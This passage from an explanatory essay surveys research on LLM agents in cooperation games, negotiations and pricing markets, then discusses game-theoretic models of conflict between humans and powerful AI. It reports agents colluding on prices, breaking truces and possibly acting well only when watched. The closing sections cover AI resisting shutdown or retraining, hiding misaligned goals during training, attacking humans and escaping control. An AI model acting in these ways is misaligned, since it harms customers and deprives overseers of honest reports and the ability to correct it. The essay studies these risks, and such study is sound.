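- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and whoever named it takes a further $2 from the other

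Six models played in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

One rule adds a mediator, which plays for anyone who delegates to it and follows a plan that everyone can see. Suppose the mediator in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. Another rule lets players agree on enforceable payments. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator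 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that score best.

| Added rule | Average score | After users switch models |
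|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records visible too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked poorly as a way to encourage cooperation, which is a problem for agents that deal mostly with strangers. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Giving them more information about other players slightly reduced cooperation.

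Points were also divided unequally under contracts, which the average doesn't show. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have got from universal cooperation, because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, with a wide margin of error (0.29), and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

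These scores mostly show whether a selfish agent can recognise when cooperation benefits it. The models usually cited their own interests to justify their choices and almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality. A developer who wants an agent to care about its counterpart should look at the results without the added rules, where cooperating leaves the agent worse off. The newer models nearly always defected in that condition, but they had been told to maximise their own points, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with a different objective would behave.

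### Long memories

Tewolde and colleagues showed models at most the last four rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the visible history from none to 80 rounds. They had seven open models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with copies of the same model playing each other. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, and they told the models to aim for long-term reward.

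Cooperation fell as memory grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten it stayed at 95% or above. The largest falls were severe:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues think cooperation declines because an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and the record of both stays in the prompt for many rounds. To test whether the length of the prompt caused the decline, they kept the length the same but replaced the real history with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially. Asking the models to answer without reasoning first also reduced the decline in many cases.

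They then fine-tuned one model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. However, 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more. The study used small and medium-sized models, and larger ones may handle a long record better. The study still shows that an agent can pass a ten-round test and fail later with the same partner.

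### When one agent is more capable

Unlike copies of one model, a company's agent and its counterpart often won't be evenly matched. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. In groups of up to ten, the agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. The researchers ranked the models by their ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and varied how long the models could reason.

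More capable agents increased the total gain and also took more from weaker counterparts. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Treaty bargaining was the least affected by gaps in capability. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve an agent's results. In the invented example, replacing the agent that made deal two with the one that made deal one would raise the total from £90 to £98 and cut the seller's gain from £42 to £5. After upgrading an agent, a developer therefore needs to retest how it treats others, even if its instructions haven't changed.

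Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured a similar gap with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, which posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting them. The researchers ran the same market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 as every agent and twice with each person having a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

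For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. The survey listed what they had bought and sold in all four runs, but not which models had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

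A customer satisfaction survey is poor evidence that an agent treats people fairly. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65 for it. Anthropic could compare the prices because it ran the same market with different agents, and a developer can do the same in a simulation. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the size of the gap may be different elsewhere.

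How much an agent gains from bargaining depends on more than its capability. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain with itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Testing it only as a buyer might therefore make it look like a hard bargainer, even though it does poorly as a seller.

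### Similar totals, different behavior

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours have private values between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing swaps, three each, and keep any increase in the value of their chips.

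To calculate the best possible result, the researchers used a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest total under a set of limits. It looks for the division of chips with the highest total value, subject to three conditions:

- the number of chips of each colour stays the same
- no player ends with less value than they started with
- nobody holds a negative number of chips

Suppose two players each have ten green and ten blue chips, and a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the first player and 90 cents to the second. Moving all ten of the first player's blue chips to the second creates $7 of surplus, and the second player has enough green chips to compensate the first. If only six blue chips change hands, the surplus is $4.20, or 60% of what was possible.

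The researchers recruited 216 people to play the games, then repeated the games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian program that updated its estimates of the other players' values after each response. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% of the best possible surplus and people reached 59%. The Bayesian program reached 74% to 80%, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini reached 42% to 45%.

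People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. The language models proposed swaps that gained them little or lost them money, sometimes offering five chips for one. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it offered, and its offers were often refused.

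Every group contained only one kind of player, so GPT-4o never met anyone who would exploit its generosity. Qian and colleagues expect that people who learn they are dealing with such an agent may bargain harder. To find missed opportunities, they checked whether a better trade came up after each one and whether the player still had the chips to take it. GPT-4o often gave away chips early that it needed for a better trade. The same check could be a useful test for agents.

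The language models in that comparison date from 2024. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in scenarios from a negotiation course. Good negotiation results don't show that an agent reciprocates. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents often worked out early what the other side wanted, but didn't reliably use this to trade one concession for another. A tester can check for reciprocity directly by changing one thing the counterpart does, such as whether it makes a concession in the third round, and seeing if the agent's next offer changes.

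### What a good score can't show

In a game, every outcome has a numerical payoff, but a real supplier may care about being paid on time, keeping a promise to someone else or not working through the weekend. The tester decides which of these the score includes. If a test includes only the two parties to a deal and scores their profits, an agent could score perfectly while its deals regularly harm other people.

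A model may also have learned the answers from its training data, which contains many descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in the training data. Renaming the moves, as Piche and colleagues did, helps only a little because a model can still recognize the game from its payoffs. Writing new cases from the agent's own line of work and keeping them private is safer.

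The wording of the prompt can matter more than the model. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the prompts told each side how patient it was, and these patience levels accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of the surplus that the experimental choices could explain. But when some Anthropic employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively, the request had no detectable effect on prices after the researchers adjusted for the sellers' higher asking prices. Perhaps patience mattered more because it was a number that both sides knew, and it had a definite effect on how much each side lost by waiting. A developer can't assume that either result applies to a different prompt.

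A single figure for how cooperative a model is means little without the test that produced it, because the same model can behave very differently depending on the prompt, language and game. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o never contributed to a public goods game when its prompt described it as selfish. When the prompt described it as cooperative, it contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese. Without added rules, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the *CoopEval* games. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, it nearly always cooperated when it moved first.

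Behavior can also change with the stakes. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which doesn't change the best strategy. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. An agent that deals fairly over £50 orders could behave differently over a £5 million contract. Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which the models knew that the tenth round was the last, and cooperation declined towards the end.

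An agent may behave well only when someone seems likely to be checking. A tidy game with round numbers looks like a test, and an agent that treats it as one may give the answer it expects the tester to want. Testers can make simulations more realistic and compare the agent's behavior with and without signs of monitoring, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue that it is being tested.

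Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent cheats in one deal out of 200, a tester who runs 100 independent deals has about a 61% chance of seeing no cheating. The tester needs about 600 deals for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the test deals resemble the real ones.

### A test plan for a negotiating agent

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that buys from small suppliers. It could proceed as follows:

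1. Before running anything, write down each side's baseline, the rule for sharing gains and the results that would stop the release. For example, the company might allow no deals below a supplier's baseline and require an average supplier's share of at least 40% when the two sides are in similar positions.
2. Write several hundred private cases based on real purchases, with known values for both sides. Include cases where the right result is no deal, and cases where a profitable deal would harm an outsider.
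3. Run each case against a copy of the agent, a weaker model, a stronger model, a program that exploits generosity and a partner that never retaliates. Have the agent sell as well as buy, and use human suppliers for some of the cases.
4. Repeat the cases with different wording, languages and signs of monitoring. Multiply the stakes by 100, extend some relationships to hundreds of rounds, and insert one accidental late delivery to see whether cooperation recovers.
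5. Report efficiency, shares, losses below the baseline, losses to exploiters and altruistic regret separately for each type of counterpart. Include the worst results as well as the averages, and read a sample of the messages for lies that didn't affect the price.
6. After release, check a random sample of real deals and ask the suppliers what they would otherwise have done. Repeat the whole test whenever the model or its instructions change.

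## Unequal parties, parties who cannot reciprocate, and outsiders

If a company asks its suppliers what they would do without its orders, it may learn that they have no other buyer. Bargaining solutions that divide gains measure those gains from that weak position, whatever caused it.

Suppose A and B in the machine-time example once ran 30 hours each and left 40 idle. Then A changed the passwords and shut B out, so A now runs 60 hours and B runs none. If they now negotiate, Nash's rule starts from utilities of (60, 0) and gives B 20 hours. Both parties gain from the deal, but B ends up with fewer than the 30 hours it had before the lockout. Rules that resist threats don't help, because A acted before the talks began.

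A designer could try three remedies, each combined with Nash's rule:

| Remedy | Hours to B | Utilities (A, B) | A's gain over walking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | (80, 40) | +20 |
| Exponents of 0.25 on A's gain and 0.75 on B's | 30 | (70, 60) | +10 |
| A guarantee of 35 hours for B | 35 | (65, 70) | +5 |
| The baseline from before the lockout | 50 | (50, 100) | −10 |

Unequal weights don't require looking into the past, but they can't give B more than 40 hours, because they divide only what remains after A gets its 60. A guarantee can protect B's basic needs without settling who wronged whom, though it may be too low to make up for the wrong. Only the fairer baseline undoes the lockout, but A would rather walk away than accept it, so it works only if A's own agent applies it and A keeps that agent, or if a court can give B its password back. Someone also has to decide how far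 back to look. If the wrong is clear and recent, changing the baseline is the right remedy. Otherwise a guarantee is more practical.

Gauthier would also reject the 60-hour starting point, but that doesn't help people who never had anything to bargain with.

### Parties with nothing to offer

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that a theory based on mutual advantage fails where power is most unequal, which is where justice matters most. Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), criticised theories that make people's rights depend on their ability to contribute. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers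 of Justice* (2006) applied the objection to people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals. She argued that social-contract theorists wrongly treated the people who choose the rules and those the rules are for as the same group.

The formulas for reciprocity have the same gap. The Shapley value gives nothing to a party who never adds anything. In Rabin's model, a baby who can't affect what the agent gets has a kindness of zero, so the agent maximises its own points. Zhou and colleagues' ledger can discourage help. If an agent starts with a balance of zero and does something worth 2 points to the baby, its balance falls to −2. Giving the same help next time adds −2 × 2 = −4 to its reward, at least until helping becomes the agent's usual behaviour. Most babies can return a favour eventually, but a farm animal can't, and people born in 2100 can do very little for anyone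 alive now.

One reply is to appoint a trustee to bargain for them. Suppose two farms share 100 units of groundwater. If their agents fail to agree, the farms race to pump it, get 40 units each and waste 20. If the agents bargain only with each other, they take 50 each and leave nothing for people who will live there in fifty years. Now add a trustee for those people, treated as a single party, and assume that each party's utility is proportional to its water. Nash's rule divides the 20 units of surplus equally, so the future residents get 6.7. If the trustee can legally stop all pumping until there is a deal, every party gets nothing without one, and Nash's rule gives each 33.3. A trustee who can bargain but has no legal rights to rely on therefore secures little. The trustee also has to judge what the absent party needs, which is easier for drinking water than for a hen's quality of life.

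Another reply, associated with Rawls, is to choose rules without knowing who you will be. If there are two farmers and eight future residents, someone who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible will give each of the ten people 10 units. The future residents then get 80 units without anyone having to bargain for them. But the designer still decides which people the chooser might turn out to be. Nussbaum objects that Rawls himself pictured people who could cooperate fully throughout their lives, and so postponed the question of severe disability.

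Scanlon considers letting trustees reject a rule on behalf of beings who can't speak for themselves. A future resident without drinking water has a stronger objection than a farmer who must grow a crop that needs less water. Comparing objections this way doesn't produce an exact number of units, and an objection doesn't become stronger when a million people share it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods because these methods better respect people as separate individuals. Under their role-based standards, a farm-management agent could have duties to animals that a tax assistant doesn't need.

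None of these replies makes protection depend on getting something back. In an agent's objective, that means a separate term or a guaranteed minimum for each absent party, which applies even if that party has done nothing for the agent.

### When cooperation is a cartel

Sellers who cooperate with each other can harm their customers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether language models would keep prices high when they could not communicate. Each simulated market had four firms, and a model set each firm's price for 200 periods. The instructions told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Each model could see recent prices and kept short notes for itself.

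Each product cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The firms faced a social dilemma. When all of them charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 per period. A firm that undercut the others by charging 1.50 earned 0.34 and reduced each rival's profit to 0.08, about what firms earn under competition.

Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and ran each combination 20 times. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

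| Models in the market | Share of the monopoly gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT firms' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that the firms lost customers, so their low profits are not evidence of competition. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to start with the highest price, but its partners priced slightly below it and made more money.

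The agents' notes often sound considerate, with words such as "cooperate" or "coordinate" in 53% of Gemini's entries and 46% of Claude's, though a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. After the first 30 periods, both usually kept their prices unchanged when a rival undercut them, so they weren't relying on swift punishment.

Under Lee's demand formula, customers lose more from monopoly pricing than the sellers gain. Raising the price from the competitive level to the monopoly level increases the four firms' combined profit by 0.48 per period, but customers lose 0.66, and the share who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%. If the sellers' objective included customers' losses with a weight above about 0.73, the monopoly price would score worse than the competitive one.

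These were small models in an artificial market, but Lee cites related evidence from a real one. In a study of German petrol stations, margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Such arrangements can also be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. With Lee's payoffs, and with permanent competition as the punishment for undercutting, a seller should keep its price high only if there is at least a 54% chance of another period.

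The way a firm deploys a model can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices against each other when they set a price every period and saw the full price history. Competition pushed prices down when agents instead worked from summaries and chose a range of prices, with probabilities, every 25 periods. Mixing the two kinds of agent could still keep prices above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and competition law generally requires an agreement. Two agents that simply learn not to undercut each other may therefore harm customers without breaking the law.

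Telling an agent not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. In the vending-machine competition, according to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing products among sellers. It also broke 11 truces with rivals. Breaking a promise is usually a failure of reciprocity, but customers may be better off when a seller breaks a promise to keep prices high. A pricing agent should therefore reciprocate with suppliers and customers and compete with rivals. Developers can support this by limiting its access to rivals' prices and checking the resulting prices.

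### Loyalty to one side

Agents in a cartel can be loyal to their principals and fair to each other while overcharging customers. In an ordinary sale, loyalty and fairness conflict more directly, because every pound the buyer's agent saves comes from the seller.

Lawyers can justify taking sides because the result may still be fair when each party has a capable advocate. This justification fails when one side has a much better agent. In a study described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Agents can also fail their own side. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500.

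An agent that secretly gives away its principal's money is no better. If a buyer asks for the lowest price and the agent pays £20 extra because the seller seems poor, the buyer has made a donation without knowing it. It is more defensible for the agent to bargain for its principal within limits the principal knows in advance, such as refusing to lie, to push anyone below their baseline or to join a deal that harms outsiders. The principal can then ask the agent to be more generous.

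Even open limits are hard to maintain when clients can switch to another agent. In version one of the machine-time example, exponents of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B give B 30 hours. A competing product with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1 gives B 10 hours, so A gains 20 points by switching. A developer that cares about counterparts may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the same minimum standards apply to both.

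### Humans and powerful AI systems

So far the agent has had a human principal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein instead consider AI systems that pursue their own goals, in conflict with ours. They argue that current law puts the two sides in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An AI company may shut down or retrain a system with the wrong goals, so the system has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

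A promise not to fight doesn't solve this, because after an all-out attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade gives each side 3 points, 1,667 trades earn a side more than the 5,000 points it would get from a successful attack.

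That calculation gives a point in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally just require more trades, but it can also put the target out of reach. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, however long trade might continue. To reach 5,000, that chance must be no more than 0.06%. Larger gains from each trade would make the target easier to reach.

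Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 points, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unpolished forum draft, adds economic dependence to the model. With moderate dependence, the AI gets 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans and 3,500 by leaving them alone, so it still attacks. With deep dependence, it gets 3,000 by attacking and 4,000 by leaving them alone, so peace becomes an equilibrium too, though each side still has to believe that the other will choose peace.

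Cano, in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to honesty during training. If an AI system expects to be deleted for admitting that it has the wrong goals, it has a reason to hide them. Cano proposes that developers respond to honest disclosure with temporary restrictions and further tests, so that the system does at least as well by cooperating as by deceiving. Suppose a system values its current goals at 100 points, loses 20 if it discloses them, and loses everything if the developer catches it hiding them. It should disclose if the chance of getting caught is at least 20%. If it also lost everything by disclosing, it would have no reason to disclose. Cano offers no experiment, and concedes that today's systems may not have such stable goals and that no incentive guarantees honesty.

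Whether any such bargain holds depends on how likely the AI is to win a conflict. Suppose peace is worth 60 points to it, while conflict costs it 10 and yields 100 with probability *p*. Peace is at least as good if

100*p* − 10 ≤ 60

which means that *p* can be at most 0.7. At 0.9, conflict is worth 80, so humans would have to make peace worth 20 points more or make conflict more costly.

Peace can also become less fair as *p* rises. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. War is worth 40% to each side, and they can divide the 20% they save by avoiding it. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to the AI and 8% to humans. Splitting the saving equally would then leave humans with 18% of all resources. Both sides still benefit from the deal, as A and B did from theirs after the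 lockout.

An AI that expects to grow stronger could also keep the peace now and attack later, and people who foresaw this might attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that legal rights could help an AI acquire the power to win. They would attach duties to those rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. They also argue that an AI could gain from trade long after it surpassed people at every task, because it would do better to spend its time on the most valuable ones. But they accept that this argument fails if the AI needs the energy that keeps people alive, or if it can win while losing almost nothing. People would then be like Hume's weak creatures, with nothing to offer and no way to resist.

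At that point, safety depends on the AI caring about people for their own sake. Suppose conflict would cost humans 80 points, and the AI's objective gives those points a weight *w*. Even if it were certain to win, it would prefer peace if

100 − 10 − 80*w* ≤ 60

so *w* would have to be at least 0.375. Incentives are still worth having, because training may fail to produce that concern and developers can't easily check whether it has. They also work best while *p* is low, which gives developers some time to find out.
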